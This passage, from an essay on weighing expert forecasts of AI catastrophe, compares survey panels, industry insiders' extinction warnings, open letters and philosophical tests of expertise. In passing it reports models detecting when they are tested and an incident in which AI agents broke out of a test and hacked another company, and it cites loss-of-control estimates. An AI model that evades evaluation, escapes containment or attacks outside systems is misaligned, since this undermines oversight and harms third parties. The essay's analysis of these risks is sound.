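Social scientists may also pay attention to different dangers. The historian Niall Ferguson expects AI to bring the next global financial crisis and the next pandemic, and possibly the next world war (*AIpocalypse Now*, 2026). None of these requires an AI to escape human control. LEAP's experts also gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040.

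### What social scientists might get wrong

A social scientist who underestimates AI will probably underestimate its danger too. Some economists expect very little from AI. Murphy and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu for the view that it will boost productivity modestly at most. Someone who believes this has little reason to study how AI could cause a catastrophe.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first round of ESPAI, offers a reason to trust AI researchers more. It cites a long-term study in which political experts predicted political outcomes less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did. Over longer periods, progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been remarkably regular. AI's performance at games and computer vision has followed similar trends, even though its dependence on scientific breakthroughs might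 make it seem harder to predict than politics. AI experts could base their forecasts on these trends, but economists could too, which makes this a better argument for looking at trends than for asking AI researchers.

Philip Tetlock, who later identified the superforecasters, conducted the study of political experts. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that Tetlock was puzzled in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. If experts could differ so much on something so important, it was unclear what made them experts.

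Economists' record in their own field is not much more encouraging. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* describes a survey by Rhys (2023), who asked people to forecast the effects of economic development programmes two to nine years ahead. The best guesses of academics who studied such programmes and those of superforecasters did not differ significantly in accuracy. The superforecasters were better at giving a range that contained the true effect.

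These results are a good reason not to treat a social scientist's probability as authoritative, but they don't justify leaving social scientists out. Neither study compared them with machine learning researchers, who might be even worse at predicting what a government will do. People who forecast badly can also have useful knowledge. For example, a political scientist might know how regulators dealt with earlier dangerous technologies, and a superforecaster could use that knowledge to estimate a sensible probability.

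### A panel from four professions

LEAP is the most serious attempt so far to put experts from different professions on one panel. At its launch it had 339 experts, counting everyone who had completed at least one of the first three surveys. The institute looked for prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, and added superforecasters and members of the public for comparison.

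| Group | Members at launch | Main ways the institute found them |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | Highly cited AI authors of various ages, and authors of top-rated papers at leading conferences |
| AI industry staff | 76 | People who had contributed to leading models, and employees of AI companies that had raised a lot of money |
| Economists | 68 | Highly cited authors on AI and technology, members of a standing panel of US economists, and people who attended economics conferences on AI |
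| Policy specialists | 119 | Research staff at institutions prominent in AI policy |
| Superforecasters | 60 | A list kept by the company Good Judgment |
| Members of the public | 1,400 | Mostly people who had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies |

The institute also invited people from Time magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI and let invitees recommend others. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of roughly monthly surveys and can win prizes for accurate or well-explained forecasts. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, nearly three times as long as the median respondent spent on ESPAI.

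LEAP's social scientists are not ideally suited to judging catastrophes. The institute chose economists for their work on technology or their general standing, neither of which requires any knowledge of war, epidemics or emergency response. LEAP has no separate group of political scientists, historians or disaster specialists. Some may be among the policy specialists, a very mixed group whose employers include the Brookings Institution, RAND, the research institute AI Now, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

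The panel may also suffer from selection effects. Of the 4,013 people on the institute's lists of candidates, only 280 (7%) completed a survey. The share was 11% on the policy list and 3.5% on the industry list. Among respondents, 28% had ties to the effective altruism movement, compared with 14% of the people invited. Murphy and colleagues defined such ties broadly, including anyone whose work focuses on AI safety.

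They adjusted for this by weighting the answers. To bring a share of 28% down to 14%, for example, each person with ties to the movement has to count as half a person, and everybody else as about 1.2 people. The adjustment made little difference to the main results of the first three surveys, but those surveys dealt mainly with AI's progress, adoption and effects on society. It could matter more for questions about catastrophe, because people in the movement have long treated AI as a serious danger. Weighting also can't correct for differences between economists who joined the panel and otherwise similar economists who declined because they thought the subject was silly.

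### Do the professions disagree?

LEAP's first three surveys found little sign that the professions disagree about AI progress. Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of the four professions on every forecast whose answer clearly indicated more or less progress. The difference was statistically significant in 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%), and chance alone would produce about 20. The extra dozen are weak evidence of real differences, because the same people answered many related questions.

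The groups had only about 70 people each, so the comparison could have missed some real differences. With groups that small, a standard statistical test reliably detects only gaps of about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers are spread) or more. Still, the results are evidence against the popular idea that economists are much more sceptical about AI progress than people who work for AI companies.

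Individual experts disagreed far more than the professions did. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, and people had solved only one of them when LEAP began. A quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, another by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. The professions' typical answers were similar, so most of this disagreement must have been within professions.

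Similar answers can all be wrong, as they were about AI's abilities. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the LEAP panel, compared the panel's forecasts and others with what happened (Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The panel's median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but AI reached 94% by September 2026. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem that same month, although formal validation could take several years.

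Machine learning researchers didn't predict this either. Todd cites ESPAI's 2024 round, at least part of which is now public, where the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an unsolved mathematics problem of that kind. Overall, Todd finds that AI experts underestimated progress less than superforecasters and the public did. This gives some support to the worry that outsiders will misjudge the technology, though economists aren't the only ones who have.

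Forecasts about the economy did better. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Someone who had predicted the technology perfectly but assumed the economy would change just as quickly would have been wrong about the economy. This is a good reason to include economists on the panel, even if they are no better than anyone else at predicting what AI will be able to do.

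### A forecast of opinion reported as a probability

The institute initially misreported one of LEAP's early results. LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. It then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. On average, the experts answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. Murphy and colleagues first reported the 23% figure as the chance of rapid progress.

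The two are different, as Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, pointed out. Somebody who predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote isn't saying that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. In the same way, two panelists could have given the answer 23% while holding very different views about AI:

| | Panelist A | Panelist B |
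|---|---|---|
| Probability of rapid progress | 10% | 40% |
| Share of the panel expected to choose "rapid" if it happens | 50% | 50% |
| Share expected to choose "rapid" if it doesn't | 20% | 5% |
| Expected share choosing "rapid" | 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 20% = 23% | 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5% = 23% |

The institute asked indirectly because it wanted to reward accurate forecasts, and it can score forecasts of the panel's votes even if people still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. The reciprocal scoring in the XPT had a similar purpose.

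By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". The new wording describes the question accurately, but it can't show how respondents understood it. At least one superforecaster later admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too. The mistake affected one question out of 18, and the report's main findings don't depend on it, but that question was the one that came closest to asking how fast AI would advance overall.

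Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario assumed enormous progress, which might have led respondents to expect more than they otherwise would have. Connacher Murphy, the report's lead author, replied that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true. In mathematics, at least, AI has since surpassed that scenario, in which it rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of open problems in the field by October 2026.

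### What the panel thinks about catastrophe

In its ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, LEAP asked respondents directly for the probability of an AI catastrophe. They gave separate answers for slow progress, where AI is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) also reports the experts' median estimates with no scenario specified.

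| Assumption about AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

None of these figures is a probability of extinction, because a catastrophe that killed just over a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive. Reporting that experts see a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity would misstate the outcome and omit the assumption of rapid progress.

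The AI experts in the XPT had given a catastrophe of this size a 12% chance by 2100, more than twice the 5% from LEAP's experts. AI advanced a lot between the two surveys, which should have made experts more worried, if anything. The most likely explanation for the drop is that the institute asked a different and broader group of people, although opinions may also have changed for other reasons.

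The survey also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Both experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035.

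Superforecasters were therefore more pessimistic than experts about the smaller disaster, although the XPT's superforecasters were much less worried than its experts about mass death. These views are compatible, because 10% of humanity is about 16 million times as many people as 50. Superforecasters may expect AI to cause serious accidents that societies will contain. LEAP could test this, but the institute's account of the survey doesn't give the superforecasters' medians for a catastrophe.

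Newspaper readers could easily get a very different idea of what experts believe. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), citing Saeri and colleagues' survey of 272 experts, reports that experts see a one-in-five chance that within five years AI will gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.3%, but their threshold for catastrophe was far higher, and Axios' figure includes cases where AI gains dangerous capabilities without causing harm.

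Respondents also disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. If progress is rapid, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with roughly 30% if it is slow. Some who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the main non-AI dangers would remain substantial on their own. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus and a weak health service let it spread, people could reasonably blame the AI, the terrorist or the health service.

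An economist who wrongly expected slow progress in AI, but otherwise agreed with the median expert, would put the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 at roughly 2% instead of 10%. Asking about each scenario separately largely avoids this problem. Even an economist who doubts that AI will ever match the best humans can say how firms and governments would respond if it did, while computer scientists can estimate how likely AI is to reach that level.

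The same questions could show why the professions disagree, if they do. If economists and computer scientists gave similar answers when asked to assume rapid progress, any remaining disagreement would be about how likely that progress is. If their answers still differed, they would be disagreeing about how well society would cope or how dangerous such AI would be. The Forecasting Research Institute reports only the experts' combined medians for catastrophe, so its figures don't show whether economists are more or less worried than computer scientists.

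## How much weight do company leaders and employees deserve?

LEAP's members from the AI industry answered the same questions as its economists, and the Forecasting Research Institute knows how many people it invited. But the public mostly hears from AI companies' staff through resignations, interviews, social media posts and open letters, where the speakers choose when to speak and what about. They may know things about AI that nobody outside their company knows, but many own shares in companies whose value depends on what people believe about AI.

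### What company staff can see

Company staff use models that the public hasn't seen. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI launched one new model and held back a more powerful one. Staff also see tests that go badly. The former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that models now detect when people are testing them, and that this is "just a daily fact" of the work. Outsiders mostly learn about such behaviour when a company decides to publish it.

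Outsiders may soon see even less of what AI companies develop. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers whether companies would release models that could greatly speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release.

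But an employee doesn't know everything that happens in the company. Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, found that it was becoming more siloed. Employees who see unreleased models also learn little from them about whether institutions could contain the damage.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September, Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, but only four months at Anthropic by his own account. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people and makes itself more capable. According to his post, AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He thought the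 companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, but he didn't call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

Coxon gave no probability. In a reply, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, also quote Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", perhaps within a few years, and that senior employees are generally more worried than junior ones.

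The next day Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at a US government institute, explained why he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over one year and 15% over three. He said he gave the numbers to communicate roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and that they did not come from a model.

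Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". But on 13 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Later that month the nonprofit Palisade Research released video testimony from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said in one video that there was at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction. In another, the OpenAI alignment engineer Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe said it was "anybody's guess" whether AI would cure cancer, take every job or leave everyone dead.

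In November Christiano gave a new figure on a podcast, speaking as a private citizen.

| Speaker | Outcome | Horizon | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, formerly of Anthropic | AI "could kill us all" | End of the decade | None given |
| Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Marks, Anthropic | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | A few years | None given |
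| Christiano, OpenAI board, September | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year | 4% |
| | | Three years | 15% |
| Nanda, Google DeepMind | Human extinction | None given | At least 10% |
| Christiano, November | AI takeover | One year | "More like" 10% than 1% |

Only Hubinger and Nanda gave a figure for extinction, and only Hubinger gave a date, so these estimates can't be combined into a claim that insiders put extinction at 10% or more. Christiano wrote that most people could die if humans permanently lost control of superintelligence. Turning his 15% into a risk of extinction would require guessing how often a loss of control would kill everybody, which he didn't estimate.

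Small changes of wording have already altered some of the claims. VandeHei and Allen open by saying that all three Anthropic researchers warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade", but Hubinger's ten years run to 2036. The "about 10%" in the headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, is the headline writer's figure and is more definite than what Christiano said. His September figure of 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1% in relative terms, since 10% is 2.5 times 4%, while 4% is four times 1%. He does seem to have become more worried, partly because AI had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. He also gave superintelligence about a one in three chance of arriving within a year if the industry doesn't slow down.

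Christiano's three-year figure is 50 times the 0.3% that LEAP's median expert gave for an AI catastrophe by 2030. Part of the gap may be because his figure is for losing control of AI, which could happen without killing a tenth of humanity, as LEAP's catastrophe would. The July incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another company, also happened between the two forecasts and may have widened the gap. Still, LEAP's experts included dozens of people from the AI industry, so the September warnings probably don't represent the industry as a whole.

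The three people who gave numbers weren't a cross-section of company staff. All of them had chosen to speak publicly, and two, Hubinger and Christiano, are alignment specialists. These two are subject to the same selection effects as other alignment specialists, though they have seen more of the technology. Coxon is a more surprising source because he worked on making models more capable, but his main claim was about what his colleagues believe. Hubinger and Marks confirmed that some people at Anthropic hold such beliefs, but neither measured how many do.

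### What people sign when they sign an open letter

Open letters seem to solve this problem because they collect hundreds of names. The best known is the 2023 statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. Its single sentence, quoted in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), says that reducing extinction risk from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living AI scientists.

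Someone could sign that sentence while believing that extinction from AI is very unlikely. The XPT's nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war below 1%, and most people would still call preventing nuclear war a global priority. A person who thought AI equally dangerous could sign sincerely, as could one who thought extinction almost certain. Even a single signatory's views can be hard to determine. Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, as a figure to offer governments. They also quote him on another occasion putting "the existential threat" at more than 50%, with no date.

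The more recent letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), has 1,171 signatories, all described as employees of frontier AI companies. They agree that there is "a real risk" of AI development accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter doesn't mention extinction or ask anyone to slow down yet.

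The signatories' comments show that they read the statement differently. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary. Christian Ryan of Anthropic was concerned about the liberties of the free world. Counting all three as people who fear extinction would go beyond what Schulman and Ryan wrote.

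It is also unclear what share of employees the 1,171 signatories represent. If the companies employed 10,000 people who could have signed, about 12% did, but if they employed 50,000, only about 2% did. Which companies to count is debatable too. Field and colleagues count five frontier companies (xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic), which would exclude Schulman's company. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared their manager's reaction, never seen the letter, or wanted something much stronger.

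The letter is better evidence about company leaders. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, which shows that concern about losing control of AI extends beyond junior staff and safety teams. But the leaders' signatures make the other names a little less informative, because an employee takes less risk by signing something the chief executive has already signed.

### Are the warnings marketing?

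Many people suspect that the companies benefit from warnings of extinction. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), sceptics regard talk of a threat to humanity as part of an effort to make AI products seem all-powerful. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned. Benthall (2026), a critic of the warnings, also remarks on the timing in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*.

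VandeHei and Allen report another suspicion, that the companies want regulation that would favour them over smaller competitors. This would be regulatory capture, in which an industry obtains rules that serve its own interests instead of the public's. If every AI developer had to spend $50 million a year on safety tests, a company with revenue of $50 billion could easily afford it, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would have to close.

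One reply is that some people have warned at a cost to themselves. Coxon told Mills that Anthropic employees don't own their shares outright until they have worked there for six months, and that he left two months before then. He therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives seems unlikely to make those shares more valuable.

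A warning is much better evidence of sincerity if the speaker gives up something valuable to make it, so a resignation can be more convincing than a speech. Some invented probabilities illustrate this. Suppose an executive has an 80% chance of warning the public if they believe in the danger and a 40% chance if they don't, because the publicity is useful. A warning then only doubles the odds that the executive is sincere. Suppose a researcher has a 5% chance of giving up a large shareholding to issue a warning if they believe in the danger and a 0.1% chance if they don't. That warning multiplies the odds that the researcher is sincere by 50.

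Sceptics have looked for signs that the resignation was a publicity campaign. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, reports that The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, so he had evidently arranged the coverage. Critics also say he spent six weeks at Anthropic, not four months. Planning the coverage doesn't make his warning insincere, since anyone with an important message would want people to hear it. The short stay is a better objection because it limits what he could have learned about Anthropic, though not about OpenAI.

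The other common reply is that the warnings are older than the companies. In 1966, the mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion, in which AI designs ever better AI. Christiano and Amodei wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016, and Amodei co-founded Anthropic in 2021 (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Benthall accepts that such worries helped motivate many founders of AI companies. The founders can't have invented the concern to sell products that didn't exist. They might still emphasise it more when it helps them, so the history is better evidence that they believe in the danger than that they describe its size accurately.

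None of this shows that the warnings are correct. A person can give up a fortune for a mistaken belief. Some founders also started AI companies because they were already worried about the risk, which is another selection effect.

### Which way self-interest pushes

A company about to sell shares would like investors to think that its technology is extremely powerful and fully under control, so its staff have a motive to exaggerate what AI can do and play down the danger. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence would not help sell shares. The warnings could complicate the company's share offering, according to The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire*.

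Anthropic also planned to tell investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to The Jerusalem Post. This is weaker evidence of what its leaders believe, because companies selling shares have legal reasons to list every serious risk they can think of. Investors may sue over one they leave out.

Anthropic, at least, could overstate the risk to help it recruit. It has long presented itself as the most safety-minded of the leading companies, and researchers who fear AI may prefer an employer who shares their fear. Companies could also overstate the risk in the hope of favourable rules, although one that frightens governments too much may get a ban instead.

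Fear of reprisal probably leads employees to understate their concerns, because they could lose their job, their shares or their colleagues' goodwill. Staff who took part in Palisade's project complained that AI companies celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. Employees who stay also have a reason to convince themselves that the risk is acceptable, because otherwise they would have to explain why they are adding to it. People who leave in protest have a reason to believe that the danger is grave, because that would justify what they gave up.

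The best test of whether executives' warnings are marketing is whether they sound more worried in public than in private. Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers do the reverse, choosing sensible-sounding words for the press but expressing fear in private. VandeHei and Allen report that the dozens of company insiders they spoke to over several months sounded increasingly concerned. Both accounts are second-hand. But the OpenAI respondents to Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey were worried well before ChatGPT made the company famous, and they had no obvious reason to advertise to a fellow researcher.

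Self-interest doesn't seem to explain the high estimates, and it may have kept some people quiet. It probably matters more when company leaders discuss what to do about the danger, because even a chief executive who believes that AI could kill everyone has a financial incentive, worth billions of dollars, to conclude that their own company should carry on. Coxon wrote that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving AI's abilities. Amodei agreed with much of the diagnosis, but in an essay published the day before the CNN interview he wrote that pacing AI "does not mean halting model training". Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, complained that the companies exaggerate how much they need each other's cooperation to slow down.

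Statements that embarrass the speaker's own organisation deserve extra weight. Christiano sits on the OpenAI board's safety committee, yet in November he said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He wanted developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft, which would take months at least. He conceded that few people share this view.

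### Researchers inside and outside the companies

Severin Field, who had earlier surveyed AI experts about their familiarity with safety research, led the 25 interviews. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues spoke to seven researchers at frontier companies, four who had left them, nine academics and five others. They promised the interviewees anonymity, which reduces the incentive to promote an employer or hide an unpopular opinion. The results came out in March 2026.

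The interviews covered AI that automates AI research, particularly whether it would cause an intelligence explosion, and did not include a question about the probability of extinction. Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But academics doubted explosive growth more than company researchers did. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while several academics thought it would require major breakthroughs. Interviewees who had left the companies had mixed views.

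The participants offered several explanations. A former company researcher stressed having watched AI improve from the inside and having seen one objection after another turn out to be false. Company researchers also said that their leaders encourage discussion of these scenarios. One PhD student said that academics who raise them risk "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, and the field's long history of broken promises gives academics some reason for it. Other participants said that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and that companies have to impress investors.

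So academics have a stake in the answer too. A professor who fears ridicule or losing a grant has a reason to understate the chance of an intelligence explosion, just as an employee with shares may have a reason to overstate it.

The sample is too small and unusual to show how large the divide is. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and Field and colleagues found ten of them through recommendations and professional contacts. They recruited others for having written about AI that improves itself, so academics in general may be even more doubtful. Field alone drew up the categories for the answers, and the team used Anthropic's model Claude to help sort participants into them.

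There was less of a divide in the larger LEAP and ESPAI surveys, where people in industry answered much as other researchers did. But those surveys included many people from outside the leading companies, or covered slower kinds of progress, so they don't rule out a real difference in views on explosive growth.

Events since the interviews have favoured the company researchers' views. One PhD student doubted that current language models could come up with groundbreaking ideas, but AI has since solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. This is a good reason to listen to company staff about how quickly AI will improve, but a much weaker reason to accept their estimates of extinction risk, which depend on much more than the pace of progress.

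### The certainty trough

The interviews seem to conflict with an idea that O'Donovan and colleagues used to criticise ESPAI. Donald MacKenzie, who studied the guidance of nuclear missiles, argued that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step removed, because the people who produce the knowledge see its weaknesses, while the technology's other supporters rely on their reports. Outsiders who distrust the institutions behind the technology, or who back a rival one, are also very uncertain. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because uncertainty dips among the supporters in the middle.

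Most of the frontier company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought the path to automated research was clear, while the academics were more divided. This is awkward for the theory, which implies that company researchers should be the least certain if they are the people closest to AI. Marks's remark that senior staff are more worried is also awkward for it. Senior managers are further from the daily research and committed to its success, so one might expect them to be the most confident that all will be well.

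However, company researchers are much less certain about what would follow. One told Field and colleagues that he couldn't see past the moment AI starts improving itself quickly, which he compared to an event horizon. Christiano called his forecast for the full automation of AI research extremely uncertain, with a range from several months to several years. Hubinger's estimate is uncertain too. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance is less sure of the outcome than someone who gives it 0.1%, even though 10% sounds bolder. So people close to the technology may be confident about its progress but unsure about its consequences, which at least partly fits MacKenzie's idea.

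Who counts as close to the work is also debatable. A company researcher does the experiments but also belongs to an organisation committed to their success, and a professor may understand the methods well without ever having used the most advanced models. If the theory's defenders can change how close they rate people after seeing their answers, no result could count against the theory. A fair test would rate each person's closeness in advance, for example by their access to unreleased models and the share of their time spent on experiments. It would then ask everyone for a range of dates and probabilities, and check whether the people closest to the work gave the widest ranges.

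## Is there a principled way to weigh one group against another?

Anyone who wants a single estimate of the risk has to decide how much weight to give each group's answer, and can easily do this unfairly without noticing. Someone already worried about AI can dismiss the superforecasters because they don't build it, while a sceptic can dismiss the alignment specialists on the grounds that they probably chose the job because they were already worried. A principled method would be one that both could accept before seeing which answer it favoured.

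Philosophers have studied a general version of this problem. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between experts who disagree, and discusses five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of their competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

Under Goldman's definition, an expert must have a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to use them to answer new questions. Knowing somewhat more than most people isn't enough, so a group could know more than any other about extinction from AI and still not be experts on it.

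### Judging experts by their arguments

Laypeople usually can't check an expert's technical premises, but Goldman suggests they can learn something from watching a debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth answers are a much weaker sign, because they may only reflect practice at debating.

Alignment specialists might win most debates about AI even if they were wrong, because few people have worked as hard on the opposing case. The 2023 adversarial collaboration was a fairer contest, and it had no obvious winner.

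It helps laypeople that much of the argument isn't technical. Anyone who follows the news can understand a dispute about whether governments would shut down a profitable AI system after a serious accident, and judge it at least partly on its merits.

### When agreement is worth something

Goldman is wary of judging a view by how many people hold it. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them add no evidence, because they would have agreed whether or not the guru was right.

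A calculation with invented numbers shows why. A reader thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true, so the odds are 1 to 4. An expert has an 80% chance of believing such a claim if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. On learning that the expert believes it, the reader should multiply the odds by 80 ÷ 20 = 4, which makes them even, or 50%. Then a second expert agrees. The reader should now multiply the odds by this ratio:

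(chance that the second expert agrees with the first if the claim is true) ÷ (chance that the second expert agrees with the first if the claim is false)

| Second expert | Chance of agreeing if the claim is true | Chance of agreeing if it is false | Reader's final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind follower of the first | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Usually follows the first, right or wrong | 80% | 80% | 50% |
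| Partly independent | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Fully independent | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Goldman proves the general result behind the top two rows. A second expert's opinion counts only if that expert might have noticed a mistake that the first one missed. The two needn't have worked in isolation, because the opinion of someone who hears a colleague's reasons, looks hard for flaws and finds none still counts.

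Many alignment specialists have read the same arguments and know each other's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent people. The XPT's superforecasters revised their answers in teams after seeing one another's forecasts. Machine learning researchers answered ESPAI separately, so they seem more independent. But many had barely thought about extinction, and independent answers provide little evidence if people are guessing.

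Averages run into a similar limit. If *n* people make errors of similar size, and *r* is the correlation between any two people's errors, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent people:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the correlation between respondents were 0.2, the 59 respondents from the Summit on Existential Security would provide as much information as 4.7 independent people, and ESPAI's 2,778 respondents as much as 5.0. Nobody knows the real correlations, and they probably differ between the groups. But even a modest correlation makes a survey's size almost irrelevant to how accurately it estimates the risk.

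Goldman accepts that the number of people who hold a view can matter when they are at least partly independent. A layperson may have good reason to think scientists are, because they often criticise each other's work. But a small group of reliable and independent people can outweigh a larger one. For example, Goldman says creationists wouldn't become more credible than evolutionary biologists by outnumbering them.

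### Credentials, interests and track records

All three groups have credentials of a sort, whether a paper at a leading venue, the title of superforecaster or an invitation to the Summit. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because people award them to candidates who have mastered what the awarders consider the basics. Anyone who doubts the judgement of the Summit's organisers should therefore give little weight to their invitations.

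Credentials also seem to be a poor guide to accuracy in general. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, cite a review of six panels whose members rated each other's expertise. The ratings correlated with years of experience and publication record, but not with how well the members performed. Another study weighted experts by their citations and found that the combined answers could be very inaccurate.

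Experts' interests are easier for a layperson to check. Goldman cites a finding that 38% of nonprofit-funded studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. If only one of two experts has such an interest, it makes sense to trust the other. But company staff, academics and alignment specialists all have something to gain from particular answers about AI risk. Superforecasters probably have the least at stake, which counts in their favour but doesn't show that their forecasts are accurate. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is harder to detect, because the other experts a layperson might consult would have it too.

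Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. In 2000, an ordinary person couldn't tell whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see for themselves. By checking enough such predictions, laypeople can recognise expertise they don't have.

Nobody can build up a track record of predicting human extinction, and in the XPT, participants' accuracy on other questions was almost unrelated to their views of the long-run risks. Waiting to see who is right doesn't help much either, because a 25% risk by 2100, spread evenly, is about 0.4% a year, and even someone who believed that estimate would expect humanity to survive almost any given year.

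### Can experience teach people to judge this?

Even without a track record, one can ask whether a person's experience could have taught them to judge a question well. Daniel Kahneman made his name studying errors in human judgement, and Gary Klein studied the skill of firefighters and nurses. The two psychologists expected to disagree about expert intuition and found that they mostly didn't. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, set two conditions for trusting it:

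- The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable signs of what will happen.
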